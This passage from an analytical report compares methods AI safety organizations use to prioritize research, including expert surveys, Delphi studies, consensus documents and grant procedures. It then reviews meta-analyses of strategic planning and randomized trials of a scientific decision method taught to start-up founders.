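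In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study for MIT between September and November 2025. Their 272 experts assessed 24 risks, with 34 to 163 experts rating each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

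Even with so many raters, the top risks received nearly equal severity scores. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each averaged 3.49 out of 5, power centralization 3.47, and false information 3.44. A difference of 0.05 is too small to justify choosing one project over another. The estimated chances of catastrophe differed more, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, but their margins of error still overlap.

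The study also ranks risks, but a research team has to choose projects. All three of the nonprofit's proposals address dangerous capabilities, so knowing that this risk is severe does not help the staff choose among them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was, but they did ask for a second set of estimates that assumed sensible, cost-effective precautions. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for both risks, to 7% for competitive dynamics and 12% for dangerous capabilities. The size of the fall may not show how tractable a risk is, because, as the team warns, risks that start higher also have further to fall.

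### Do experts favor their own fields?

Both teams asked people to rate the subjects they knew, which keeps out uninformed guesses but means that different people rated different areas. If researchers who build tests for dangerous abilities are more enthusiastic about their work than privacy researchers are about theirs, testing will rank higher than privacy even if it is no more valuable.

O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal. But people who believe in their own work would also produce that result. Since respondents chose the categories, it would be surprising if many had found nothing in them worth funding.

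There is some evidence against a general bias toward one's own specialty. The three people who rated the importance of double descent, a puzzle about why very large networks generalize well, gave it an average of 2. In the MIT study, experts rated severity only within their own specialties, but everyone could choose three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th for severity, so the people who knew it best may have been less worried than the rest, though the two questions differ too much for a firm conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking future respondents to name their specialties, which would let analysts compare how specialists and non-specialists rate the same area.

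The results also depend on who is on the panel. Among the 43 respondents who described themselves in the 2025 survey, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and only one had a government job. In the MIT study, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and some had volunteered, so the study may have attracted people who were already worried. A later section covers whether even a well-chosen panel can predict which research will succeed.

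### How the formula affects the order

Two areas near the middle of the 2025 survey show how much depends on multiplying the ratings:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 7.50 | 13.06 |
| Better ways of finding out what people want from AI | 3.60 | 3.67 | 7.27 | 13.20 |

Access control comes out ahead if the two ratings are added and behind if they are multiplied. For a given sum, the product is largest when the ratings are equal, so multiplying penalizes an area that is strong on one question and weak on the other. This makes sense because working on a vital problem is worth nothing if nobody can make progress on it.

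That reasoning works only if the ratings measure quantities, and a scale of agreement does not. Strong disagreement counts as 1, not 0, so an area that every rater thought was vital but completely hopeless would score 5 × 1 = 5 and rank above the lowest-ranked area, which scored 4.67. The scale also stops at 5. A respondent who strongly agreed that one area would prevent an accident with 200 deaths and that another would prevent human extinction would give both a 5. An organization that cares mainly about extinction would need to ask a different question.

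Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried a more elaborate formula. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, produced this agenda with RAND and others. The team drew up about 60 possible projects after interviewing five experts. Fourteen people at a workshop then added ideas and rated the importance of the resulting 68 projects. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts by searching public sources. The team then calculated:

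cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 represents the new project, assuming that every effort contributes equally. This accounts for neglectedness, which the 2025 survey left out. The team also converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions it had given the raters.

Only one project, developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems, ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. It came second for cost-effectiveness, but the published list of the ten most cost-effective areas omits it, apparently because it was already on the importance list. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI had the highest importance score, 46.89, but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security guidance had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29,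 and scored 8.75 for importance.

The published scores show why the two lists differ so much. Importance varies by a factor of about five across the twenty leading projects, but the second list divides it by a number that runs from about 4 for the guidance hub to well over 1,000 for confidential computing. The second list therefore mostly ranks projects by how easy and uncrowded they are. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. The 2025 survey found the same pattern with different experts and a simpler formula, and confidential computing looked important but difficult in both.

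A high ratio also doesn't measure the total benefit. The nonprofit might finish a guidance hub in a few months and still need work for twelve researchers for the rest of its two years.

Stretching the scale made the importance scores more sensitive to individual ratings. If one of the fourteen raters had raised a project's rating from 4 to 5, its average would have risen by at least 6.4 points, more than the 4.2 points between first and fourth place.

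Gekker and colleagues disclose that several recommendations, including auditing protocols and specifications for red-teaming, match services that Irregular sells. These two came second and third on cost-effectiveness. The scores came from the workshop and the later interviews, both of which Irregular's staff helped design. RAND told the paper's reviewers about the conflict and asked them to check whether the method favored the company.

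### Agreement by drafting

Governments and companies with competing interests may find it easier to agree on a text than on scores. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an eight-member committee combined research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and earlier agendas. It sent the draft to more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries and revised it over several rounds. The final text, which aims to record points of broad agreement, sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. O'Brien and colleagues list it among overviews of the field that don't explicitly rank research directions.

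*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes somewhat further by singling out three sets of priorities as critical because of the previous year's events: preventing and withstanding misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling AI that resists oversight. It does not rank the three. It also lists urgent research under seven policy headings, from cyberattacks to mental health.

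This method is good at finding work that rivals will accept. The 2026 text compares safety research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for sales. The method is less suited to deciding what to drop, because deleting a paragraph may lose the support of the people who work on that topic, while adding one offends nobody. The nonprofit would probably find all three of its proposals in the document, and most of its competitors for funding would probably find theirs too.

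The 2026 text describes the science on AI-generated abuse images as comparatively mature and says that progress depends mainly on common standards, adoption and safeguards that are hard to remove. A ranking of research can miss this point. An organization in that area might do more good by persuading companies to use existing methods than by inventing new ones.

### How quickly a ranking ages

O'Brien and colleagues began consulting experts in October 2024 and published in May 2025. Their paper already listed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a development the survey had missed. Respondents had also proposed 16 research directions beyond the survey's 105. The MIT team published in June 2026, seven months after its last round.

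The survey's 2025 ranking left out tests of how well AI can automate AI research because they received too few ratings, an omission that now looks serious. By October 2026, METR was measuring how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, and its findings matter to almost every plan in the field. A nonprofit that worked only from the ranking would not have seen this topic.

The Singapore texts changed too. In the 2026 edition, the organizers made societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, a fourth main heading because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. But testing for dangerous abilities was prominent in both the 2025 survey and the 2026 Singapore text. An organization could use the previous year's ranking to check for gaps in its own list, but it should not rely on the exact order. O'Brien and colleagues propose a survey that stays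 open and updates continuously, which would help if enough experts kept answering it.

### One plan or many bets

The people who produce these agendas generally want more coordination. O'Brien and colleagues argue that without guidance, funders and newcomers may put their resources into the most visible groups and the prevailing style of research. Some problems are also too large for one organization. Gekker and colleagues add that attackers share tools and coordinate their campaigns, while defenders often work alone.

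The argument for independent bets is that experts may all be wrong in the same way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns about handing safety research to AI agents, but part of its argument also applies to people. Researchers who share assumptions, methods and biases tend to make similar mistakes, so a large body of agreeing results can mislead. As an invented example, if five teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding a method that works, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If all five adopt a plan that depends on a single assumption with a 20% chance of being right, the probability is at most 20%.

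The existing agendas are not very independent. The 2025 survey and the 2025 Singapore text both drew on the same review of open problems in language model safety. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised on the survey, contributed to the Singapore text and co-wrote Irregular's agenda. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weaker evidence for their priorities than it would be without this overlap, though Shlegeris may well be right about what matters.

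A published ranking can also become wrong because people follow it. Under Irregular's formula, if no guidance hub existed yet, setting one up would halve the score for a second, from 2.29 to about 1.15, and move guidance hubs from first place to third. The 2025 survey has no such correction, so an area would keep its high score however many teams moved into it.

Funding independent bets can also leave each one with too little money. If a project needs $10 million to get anywhere, dividing that sum among five teams could produce five failures. A shared plan makes more sense when people already know what has to be built, as with incident reporting and common test facilities, which are worth more when everyone uses the same ones. It makes less sense for research in which nobody knows which approach will work. The nonprofit's staff should therefore coordinate the evaluation infrastructure with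 other organizations before building it. The theory project would add most to the field if it rested on assumptions that few other teams shared.

### From a ranking to a budget

A funder has to decide how much money to give, and a ranking of areas doesn't settle that, since the top area might need only $1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a procedure that addresses amounts directly. The fund, which supports AI safety groups among others, appoints "recommenders" to assess applications. For each applicant, a recommender specifies a marginal utility function, which is an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant has already received. A recommender might rate the invented nonprofit's first $500,000 very highly because it would keep the monitoring team together, but rate its fifth million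 below another group's first.

The recommenders and the funder then simulate many ways of delegating the money among the recommenders to see what grants each would produce. The 2024 round had three tracks, called Main, Fairness and Freedom. An applicant with one enthusiastic supporter can do well when that recommender has money to allocate, so the procedure shows disagreements that an average would hide. The fund uses the procedure to set grants, so it clearly affects decisions, but showing that it leads to better grants would require comparing it with another method.

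There is much less evidence that the rankings and shared agendas affect decisions. None comes with a documented case of a funder or safety organization moving money or staff because of it. Such influence would be hard to see from outside, and a report published with its ranking could hardly record what readers did afterward.

A funder's priorities can resemble an expert ranking without having been influenced by it. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend $40 million across 21 research topics. One topic, whether models can hide dangerous behavior, is close to the area that came sixth in the survey, but the call for proposals closed in April 2025, a month before the ranking appeared.

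## Surveys that compare organizations with and without formal planning

Nobody has shown that a ranking of AI safety research improves an organization's choices. Management researchers have far more data on the related question of whether organizations that plan formally do better than those that don't. They have studied it for over half a century, mostly with surveys. In a typical study, managers at companies or public agencies describe how they plan, and the researchers compare their answers with a measure of each organization's performance. Boyd's *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991) pooled 29 samples covering 2,496 organizations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance.

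### The average result

Amoo, Lodorfos and Mahtab (2022), in *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis as recent support for planning. The meta-analysis pooled 87 correlations from 31 earlier articles. Researchers screened 919 journal articles that mentioned strategic planning, kept the 28 that measured its relationship with performance, and found three more by following citations. Sixteen of the 31 articles covered private organizations, ten covered public ones and five covered both.

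The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.229, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.186 to 0.271. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with variation in planning, which is about 5%. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57% of the organizations in the half that plans more would perform better than the median organization, compared with 43% of those in the half that plans less. Planning would be a useful habit if it caused that gap, but how much an organization plans is a weak predictor of how well it is doing.

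The narrow interval describes only the average correlation. About 92% of the variation among the 87 results was beyond what chance would produce. Based on the published spread, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.52, which could be far above or below the average.

Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2023) drew on many more studies in *Meta‐analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*. They analyzed 183 separate samples, 84 of them for the first time, and corrected for measurement error. They also found that planning and performance are positively correlated, and that the relationship is stable over time and across types of planning. It was stronger in larger firms, in manufacturing and in organizations facing high environmental uncertainty. However, the size of these effects depended on how the original studies measured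 planning and performance.

### Which planning and which performance

The 2019 meta-analysis distinguished three aspects of planning. Formality is how systematically an organization analyzes its situation, sets goals and writes plans. Comprehensiveness is how many options it considers before it chooses, and participation is how widely it involves people. The researchers then built a statistical model to estimate how the correlation changed with the aspect of planning, the kind of performance and the source of the data. These are some of the model's predictions for private organizations in the United States:

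| Aspect of planning | Kind of performance | Source of performance data | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Effectiveness | Same source as planning data | 0.417 |
| Participation | Effectiveness | Same source as planning data | 0.288 |
| Formality | Efficiency | Same source as planning data | 0.060 |
| Formality | Effectiveness | Separate source | 0.253 |

Comprehensiveness was linked to performance about as strongly as formality was, while participation had a clearly weaker link. For the invented nonprofit, this favors carefully comparing the three proposals over holding a large meeting where everyone speaks. But only seven of the articles measured participation, and involving more people may have benefits that performance measures miss, such as keeping staff whose proposals are rejected.

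Effectiveness means achieving the organization's goals, and efficiency means getting more out of the same resources. The near-zero prediction for efficiency makes some sense, because planning takes staff time. The high figure for effectiveness is less encouraging than it looks, because an organization that writes down its goals can aim for them but can also choose goals it knows it will reach. For example, Anthropic met its red-teaming goal early, which would count as effectiveness even if another goal would have been better.

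In the model, the relationship did not differ clearly between public and private organizations, or between the United States and other countries. This gives some reason to think it is not limited to American business.

### When one manager rates everything

Most of the articles took their data on both planning and performance from a single source, usually one survey. This can cause common-source bias, because one manager's mood can affect both answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring performance with financial records, government data or outside ratings.

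In the table, moving to a separate source reduces the predicted correlation from 0.417 to about 0.25, and the share of variation in performance associated with planning falls from about 17% to 6%. The 95% interval for the reduction in correlation is about 0.04 to 0.29, so the reduction could be trivial or could remove most of the original correlation.

Common-source bias may not explain the whole drop. Outside records often measure something different from what a manager has in mind, such as this year's accounts rather than progress toward a long-term goal. Random measurement error also makes real relationships look weaker, which is why Boyd thought the early studies underestimated the effect of planning. Amoo and colleagues add that many of those studies sorted firms into only two or three groups by how much they planned. A firm that wrote a two-page memo would then be grouped with one that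 spent a year on serious analysis, if both counted as having a plan.

Researchers have had a similar argument over decision comprehensiveness. Samba, Tabesh and colleagues (2021), in *Method in the madness?*, concluded from a meta-analysis that its positive relationship with firms' results was probably an artifact of subjective outcome measures. Miller and McKee (2021), in *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*, reexamined the analysis and reported new findings that cast doubt on this conclusion. The size of the bias remains unresolved, but a safety organization should give more weight to the separate-source figure, since its own staff would be tempted to overrate a process they had chosen.

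### Studies that nobody published

Journals prefer clear findings, so studies that found no benefit from planning may never have appeared. One sign of this would be larger correlations in small studies than in big ones, because a small study needs a large correlation to reach statistical significance.

The 2019 meta-analysis used two tests for this pattern. Begg's test, which compares the rank order of the results, narrowly failed to detect bias, with a score of 1.88 against the usual threshold of 1.96. Egger's test, which fits a line through the results, found strong evidence of bias, though real differences between small and large organizations can also produce this result. Together, the tests suggest some bias, and the researchers concluded that they could not ignore the possibility.

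An earlier meta-analysis, *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), pooled 39 studies of 5,223 firms and found that firms with strategic planning performed better by an average of 0.257 standard deviations. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13 if the groups are the same size. The analysis then used trim and fill, a method that estimates the results of studies that seem to be missing and adds them to the average. The gap fell to 0.109, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05, and its margin of error included zero. The corrected figure is rough because it relies on guesses about what the missing studies found, but unpublished studies could account for much of the apparent benefit.

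### Does planning cause better performance?

Even a perfectly measured correlation between planning and success could exist without planning helping anyone, because successful organizations may have more money to spend on planning. Forbes (2007), in *Reconsidering the Strategic Implications of Decision Comprehensiveness*, raises the same problem for research on how firms make decisions, and notes that a study that measures each firm only once can't rule it out.

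Good management could also account for the whole correlation. Suppose managerial skill has a correlation of 0.48 with both planning and performance, and nothing else connects planning to performance. Planning and performance would then have a correlation of 0.48 × 0.48, or about 0.23, which is the average in the 2019 meta-analysis.

Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *How do chief executive officers make strategy?*, a survey of 262 chief executives who had studied at Harvard Business School. Firms with more structured strategy practices grew faster and made more profit, especially in industries where strategy is more complex. The advantage seemed to come from appointing a chief executive with a structured style, not from other features of the firm. This counts against the idea that rich firms simply buy more planning. But a firm that appoints a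 structured chief executive also gets that person's other abilities, so good management could still explain the advantage.

Yang and colleagues also used a change in Harvard's curriculum to study where these habits come from. They compared executives who studied there before and after the change, who should otherwise have been similar, and found that business education can have a lasting effect on how people make strategy. An organization could therefore teach its staff to plan in a more structured way. However, the comparison does not show whether the executives' practices made their firms more successful.

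*Inertia And Creeping Rationality In Strategic Decision Processes* followed up 45 firms in two industries by repeating earlier studies' questionnaires in 1986. It found that the firms' comprehensiveness had changed only modestly. If habits are this stable, one good or bad year probably does not alter them much, which makes reverse causation somewhat less likely in the short run. But stable habits are harder to separate from a firm's other stable traits, such as its culture. Randomized trials, which the next section covers, avoid both problems.

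### Mintzberg's criticism

In 1994 the management scholar Henry Mintzberg published a widely read attack on strategic planning. *Strategic Planning Research* (Wolf and Floyd, 2013) summarizes his argument as saying that strategic plans do not produce real strategy. Mintzberg argued that organizations develop strategy by acting and learning from the results, and that in the extreme case, making a strategy and carrying it out are inseparable. Critics in this tradition also argue that formal plans make organizations rigid and discourage new ideas.

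Academic interest fell at about the same time. Wolf and Floyd counted 32 articles on planning in the *Strategic Management Journal* during the 1980s, but only nine from 1990 onward. Managers kept planning, although Wolf and Floyd cite a survey in which 11% were satisfied with the results. Amoo and colleagues cite surveys by the consulting firm Bain & Company in which satisfaction was high. Neither finding settles whether planning works, because people's satisfaction with planning may not reflect how useful it is.

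The surveys don't support the claim that planning usually harms organizations by making them rigid, because the average correlation between planning and performance is positive. Planning may still harm some organizations, since the range of plausible results extends below zero. Firms that found a plan harmful may also have dropped it before anyone surveyed them.

Mintzberg's claim about where strategy comes from is much harder to test with these data, because the surveys measure whether an organization has a planning process and seldom whether its important ideas came from it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for instance, formed its views over years of conversation and learned from disappointing experiments before it published a procedure. If surveyed today, the team might report a structured process and good results. Those answers would strengthen the correlation between planning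 and performance, even though much of the learning came before the procedure.

Amoo and colleagues also point out that researchers have mostly assessed whether firms can produce a plan, and have neglected whether anyone carries it out. A plan that staff ignore should not improve performance, except perhaps by impressing outsiders, which a later section discusses. The surveys count against the claim that planning is generally harmful, but they leave open whether good strategy comes from plans or from learning. The conclusion in the 2019 meta-analysis that criticisms like Mintzberg's lack empirical support therefore goes too far.

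### How much analysis in a fast-changing field?

AI safety organizations might worry that careful analysis takes too long when the technology changes within months. Management researchers have argued about this since 1984, when Fredrickson and Mitchell studied firms in an unstable industry. Firms that made strategic decisions more comprehensively, for example by generating many options and analyzing each one thoroughly, performed worse. A companion study by Fredrickson found the opposite in a stable industry.

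Fredrickson and Mitchell reasoned that managers in a stable industry can work out which factors matter and how they relate, but that in an unstable one, opportunities and threats change before anyone can understand them. Other researchers argue that managers in a stable industry need analysis less, because they already know the industry from experience, and that rapid change makes old knowledge unreliable and collecting new information more valuable.

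In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985. Her research group interviewed every member of each firm's top management team and reconstructed one or two major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. On average, four firms took 2.8 months to decide and the other four took 14 months.

The fast teams used at least as much information as the slow ones and usually compared more options at once. One fast firm, which Eisenhardt calls Zap, needed money, so it considered a strategic alliance, a public share offering, bank loans and venture capital at the same time, while negotiating with several possible partners. When its preferred partner withdrew, Zap quickly made a deal with another. A slow firm, Presidential, spent nine months on a single product option. After that option collapsed, it took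 another five months to find a new one.

The pattern had exceptions. Triumph, a fast firm, and Omicron, a slow one, each considered two options at once, but Triumph chose a product in six weeks while Omicron took a year over one decision. Triumph's managers followed current sales, engineering schedules and cash, whereas Omicron's spent about six months preparing a forecast of technical trends.

The faster firms generally did better afterward, and one of the slow ones went bankrupt. Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous" because many other things affect a firm's results. Eight firms are too few to separate those influences. For example, Omicron's sales rose by 50% after a new chief executive sped up its decisions, but he made several other changes.

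Her results are compatible with Fredrickson and Mitchell's because comprehensiveness combines the number of options a team considers with the time it spends on each, and a team can consider many options while spending little time on each. Comparing options helps people see the strengths and weaknesses of each one and gives them a fallback. Long analysis of a single option does neither, and the facts may change before it ends. Eisenhardt suggests that earlier researchers also failed to distinguish forecasts, which take time to prepare, from current information, which managers can use immediately.

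Forbes offers a second explanation, based on the difference between uncertainty and ambiguity. Under uncertainty, people understand roughly how outcomes arise but don't know which one will occur, while under ambiguity they don't understand the process well enough to assign probabilities. He expects thorough analysis to improve decisions only when plenty of relevant information is available and its meaning is clear. A film studio, for example, may have abundant data on past releases that fit several contradictory explanations of why some succeeded, and more data of the same kind would not help it choose.

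Both explanations fit the cases, but neither has strong statistical support. Forbes reviewed studies published since 1990 and found no consistent pattern in how instability changed the value of analysis. Hamann and colleagues later found that planning was more strongly related to performance where environmental uncertainty was high, which counts against a general rule that organizations should plan less in turbulent times. *Antecedents and effects of decision comprehensiveness*, a survey of 184 top executives, found that perceived uncertainty affected how much firms analyzed their decisions but not how much the analysis helped. These studies define planning, analysis and uncertainty differently, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

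The invented nonprofit faces both kinds of difficulty. It could make a better decision about building shared test environments by first asking companies which tests they would use, estimating the computing costs and checking what other groups are building. This kind of analysis cannot settle whether a ten-year theory will succeed, because experts can read the existing results differently. Eisenhardt's cases suggest that the staff should briefly compare all three proposals side by side, instead of spending months on the theory and turning to the others if it disappoints. A fixed decision date would help only if the staff compared the options before then. Two of the slow microcomputer firms waited until a deadline was close and then let the chief executive make a snap choice alone.

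### How far the results carry over to a research nonprofit

None of these results comes from a group of research nonprofits. The 2019 meta-analysis classifies its samples as private, public or mixed, with no category for nonprofits. The data may include a few research organizations, but too few to noticeably affect the findings. Public agencies are probably a closer comparison than manufacturers, since they don't aim for profit. However, unlike a transit agency, which can count passengers and late buses, a safety organization can't count the catastrophes it prevents.

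Hamann and colleagues' findings are mixed for the invented nonprofit. It is small and does not manufacture anything, which were both associated with weaker results, but it works amid great uncertainty, which was associated with stronger ones. Its age may matter too. In a meta-analysis of entrepreneurship research, Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa found that planning is beneficial, but that the size of the benefit depends on how new the firm is. They recommend combining planning with learning, which would suit a young organization that has few past projects to plan from.

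With twelve researchers, the nonprofit has more in common with a team than with a large company. *Planning and performance in teams* pooled 33 samples containing 1,885 teams and found an average correlation of 0.31 between planning and performance, which appeared robust to publication bias. But a team's plan usually covers how to do a task, such as who will write which part of the monitoring software, so the nonprofit could become much better at this kind of planning and still have chosen the wrong agenda.

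Most of these studies measure tool use and organizational results but not the decisions in between, so they skip a step on the opening section's ladder of benefits. Forbes criticizes the research on comprehensiveness for this, since theorists wrote about decision quality while most studies measured firm performance. The survey of 184 executives did measure decision quality, and found that it accounted for a large part of the relationship between comprehensiveness and performance. That supports the idea that analysis helps by improving choices, although executives who know their firm has done well may remember its decisions as better than they were.

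The surveys also concern organizations that plan for themselves. The 2019 search found no studies of planning by several organizations with a common goal, which would be the nonprofit's situation if it built test environments with other groups.

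## Randomized trials of teaching a structured decision method

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers in Italy and the UK randomly assigned start-up founders to one of two versions of a free business course. Both versions covered the same planning tools, but only one taught founders to use them the way a scientist would. The researchers followed the founders for months to see which ideas they dropped or changed and how much money they made.

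*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) describes the first trial, of 116 Italian start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) adds three trials and analyzes all four together, with 759 firms in total.

### What the founders learned

The method has four steps. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, illustrate them with an entrepreneur who wants to build an online platform for laundry shops in Milan:

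1. Theory: customers are unhappy because the shops close before they finish work, especially in families where both partners have careers. They would pay more for longer hours.
2. Hypotheses: these families want a laundry service with longer hours, and they would collect their clothes from a central pick-up point that stays open late.
3. Test: survey a representative sample of customers in the target areas.
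4. Evaluation: compare the answers with a standard written down beforehand, such as at least half of these families wanting longer hours.

The survey might support one hypothesis but not the other. If families want longer hours but prefer home delivery, the entrepreneur can revise that part of the theory and keep the rest. If the survey supports too little of the theory, the entrepreneur can pivot to a different idea or terminate the project.

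The control group used the same tools as the treatment group. Its founders filled in a business model canvas, a one-page chart of elements of a firm such as its customers, costs and income. They also learned to run interviews, surveys and A/B tests, which compare how people respond to two versions of something. Instructors gave them feedback but let them decide where to apply the tools. In the treatment group, founders had to explain why the parts of their canvas should work together, turn that explanation into hypotheses and use their surveys to test them. Each instructor taught both kinds of class, so differences in teaching skill should not have favored either group.

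The trials therefore compared disciplined use of frameworks with free use of the same frameworks. They could not show whether the canvas itself helps, because everyone had one. They also tested the four steps together, whereas the laboratory experiments in a later section test single techniques.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and 9 months in London. They also scored, from 0 to 5, how much each founder relied on theories, hypotheses and tests. The training raised this score by 0.32 points on average, a modest change in how founders made decisions.

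### Results from 759 firms

The table gives the difference between the treatment and control groups, with the p-value in parentheses. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the training had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05. A radical pivot is a major change in what a firm offers or whom it serves.

| Trial | Firms | Termination (percentage points) | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue |
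|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (.647) | +0.26 (.021) | +€10,799 (.125) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (.044) | +0.01 (.860) | +€1,517 (.136) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (.084) | −0.47 (.194) | +€3,254 (.027) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (.035) | −0.04 (.588) | +€12,228 (.164) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (.001) | −0.05 (.486) | +€6,999 (.030) |

The most convincing result is that treated firms were more likely to end their projects, by 9.8 percentage points. About 34% of all firms ended their projects during the study, so the rates were roughly 39% in the treatment group and 29% in the control group. The effect had the same direction in all four trials. Treated firms also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average (p = .009), but this estimate covers all 759 firms, so it partly reflects the larger number of treated firms that stopped at all.

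In the first trial, in 2016, treated firms made more radical pivots, but none of the later trials found this, and the pooled difference is close to zero. In the larger sample, Camuffo and colleagues found that treated firms were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once (p = .003) and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice (p = .001). They think a theory helps founders choose a better second idea, so founders have less need for a third or fourth. But a firm that stops early also has less time to pivot repeatedly, which could explain part of the pattern. The evidence would be more persuasive if researchers predicted the pattern before a new trial and then found it.

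The revenue result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Many firms earned nothing, while the top earner took in €1.49 million, enough to raise its group's average by about €3,900 on its own. *The science of navigating business uncertainty*, from the research team's business school, SDA Bocconi, reports that among the top 25% of earners, treated firms made €28,000 more. A gap of that size in a quarter of the firms would account for the whole €7,000 average difference, with no average difference among the other three quarters.

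The p-value also depends on how it is calculated. Camuffo and colleagues reasonably allowed for similarities between firms taught in the same class, but such estimates can be unreliable with few classes, and the significant result in Turin is based on only ten. Treating the 759 firms as independent and using the published spread in revenue gives a 95% interval for the pooled effect that runs from a loss of about €5,000 to a gain of about €19,000. The termination result remains clearly significant under the same check. An organization could reasonably expect the method to change which projects it stops, but could not count on better results from the projects that remain.

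### Why the method might make founders stop

Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. A founder estimates the probability that the current idea will succeed, *p*, and the probability that the next idea would succeed, *q*. The founder also has a threshold, *t*, below which an idea is not worth pursuing. The decision rules are:

- commit to the current idea if *p* is above *t*;
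- pivot if *p* is below *t* but *q* is above it;
- terminate if both are below *t*.

The training could affect these quantities in two ways. With efficient search, founders use a theory to rank ideas before working on them and try the most promising ones first. This raises *p* and *q* early on and, by itself, would lead to fewer terminations. With methodic doubt, founders who write down a theory realize that it is one of several possible accounts and could be wrong, so they demand stronger reasons before committing. This raises *t* and leads to more terminations.

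Suppose a founder gives the current idea a 55% chance and the next one 45%. The founder commits if the threshold is 50%, but terminates if doubt raises it to 60%, even though neither idea has become worse.

Because terminations rose, Camuffo and colleagues infer that doubt outweighed efficient search. They developed this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody measured the founders' thresholds. A model with two opposing forces could also have explained a fall in terminations, so the results are a weak test of it. They call for a more direct test.

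The effect may also depend on the mistakes people were making beforehand. Innovation Growth Lab, which funded the 2017 Milan trial, distinguishes "confused" entrepreneurs, who cannot predict precisely how an idea will do, from "unimaginative" ones, who fail to see opportunities. The method should lead confused entrepreneurs to drop more bad ideas and unimaginative ones to keep more good ideas. The Milan sample contained many confused entrepreneurs, which would explain why terminations went up. The same training might reduce terminations in an organization that gives up on difficult ideas too easily.

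### Did they stop the right projects?

Founders who stop more often may be recognizing weak ideas sooner, or the training may have made them too critical. In a VoxEU column on the first trial, the researchers acknowledge that the method helps only if its users predict more accurately. They expect the largest gain from middling ideas, which founders using the method would drop and others would pursue at a loss.

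Coali and colleagues followed up the 382 founders from the 2017 Milan and 2018 Turin trials. By the end of those trials, 45.3% of the treatment group had terminated their projects, compared with 31.8% of the control group. By 2023, about five years after the training, 75.8% of the treatment group's projects had ended, compared with 81.8% of the control group's. The published counts imply that 96 of the 131 control projects still active at the end of the trials had ended by 2023, compared with 58 of 104 treatment projects.

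This is fairly good evidence that the training hastened the end of many projects that would have ended anyway. If treated founders had dropped many durable projects, fewer of their projects should have survived, and that did not happen. The evidence that more of their projects survived is weak, because chance could easily explain the six-point difference. More treated projects became companies (18.9% compared with 12.5%), but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the founders. For the 100 founders who did not answer in 2023, the researchers relied on what they could find online.

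Coali and colleagues also checked whether treated founders dropped better projects than control founders did. Two consultants, who did not know which group each founder was in, rated 330 of the original pitches. Projects dropped by treated founders scored no higher than those dropped by control founders. But the scores did not clearly separate dropped projects from surviving ones, or funded projects from unfunded ones, so a real difference in quality might not have shown up in them. The share of dropped projects that had received outside funding was also almost identical in the two groups, but it appears to represent one project in each.

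Among projects still active at the end of the trials, 20.2% in the treatment group had outside funding, about twice the control group's 9.9%. This comparison favors a group that drops more of its unfunded projects, because its remaining projects will have a higher funding rate even if the training attracts no extra money. Among all founders, about 22 of 190 in the treatment group received funding, compared with 14 of 192 in the control group, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

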